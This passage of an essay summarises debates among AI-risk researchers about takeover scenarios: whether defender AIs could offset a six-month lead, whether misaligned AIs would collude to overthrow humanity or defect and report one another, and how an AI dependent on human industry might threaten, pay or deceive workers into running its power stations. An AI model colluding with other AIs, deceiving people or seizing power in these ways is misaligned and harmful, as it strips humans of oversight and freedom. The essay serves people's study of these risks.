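Buterin's defenses depend on humanity having a second AI on its side that is nearly as capable as the attacker. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, the worst case is a sudden leap, such as a discovery that multiplies computing power by 100. Whoever made that leap could use it to find the next improvements first and leave all rivals behind.

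Kokotajlo thinks defenders probably could not overcome a six-month lead. He also expects that making an AI trustworthy would slow a company by more than three months, so the trustworthy AIs would tend to be behind. Davidson replied that a takeover and the construction it requires would take years, so a six-month delay might not matter. They partly disagree about the kind of attack, since six months might decide a war between hackers but would matter less if the attacker still had to build thousands of factories.

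Several competing AIs would not protect people if none of them sided with humans. Finnveden thinks misaligned AIs would probably be motivated and able to overthrow humanity together and share the gains. Davidson replied that one of them might do better by reporting the others and making a deal with people, who could offer it legal guarantees. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, thought any such deal would be worthless because people couldn't enforce it against a superintelligence.

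Suppose ten AIs form a conspiracy and each has a 10% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. But Demski noted that even hundreds of AI companies would train their systems with similar methods and data. If the ten AIs therefore reason alike, the chance might be close to 10%. Rival AIs would protect people better if they really differed from one another, which competition among companies does not guarantee.

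### Power stations and chip factories

The last of the RAND team's four requirements, the ability to operate without people, may delay an attack more than unpredictability does. An AI that killed the people who maintain its data centers and power supply would have to replace them with robots that could also repair one another. In *AI 2027*, a robot economy can do this work by 2030. If building such an economy took until 2045, an AI that attacked in 2030 might win the war but stop working when its spare parts ran out.

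An AI that depended on human industry would harm itself by killing people, but it could still take away their freedom. It could threaten or pay people to keep its power stations running, or persuade them that they were working for their own government. Those workers could stop it only if they knew they were working for an AI and enough of them refused together.

Still, an AI in this position would have to keep a long chain of mines, factories, ships and power lines working, most of which it did not yet run. A war over Taiwan's chip factories could interrupt its supplies for years, even if neither side knew about the AI. The AI could stockpile parts or build its own factories, but both would take time and might attract attention.
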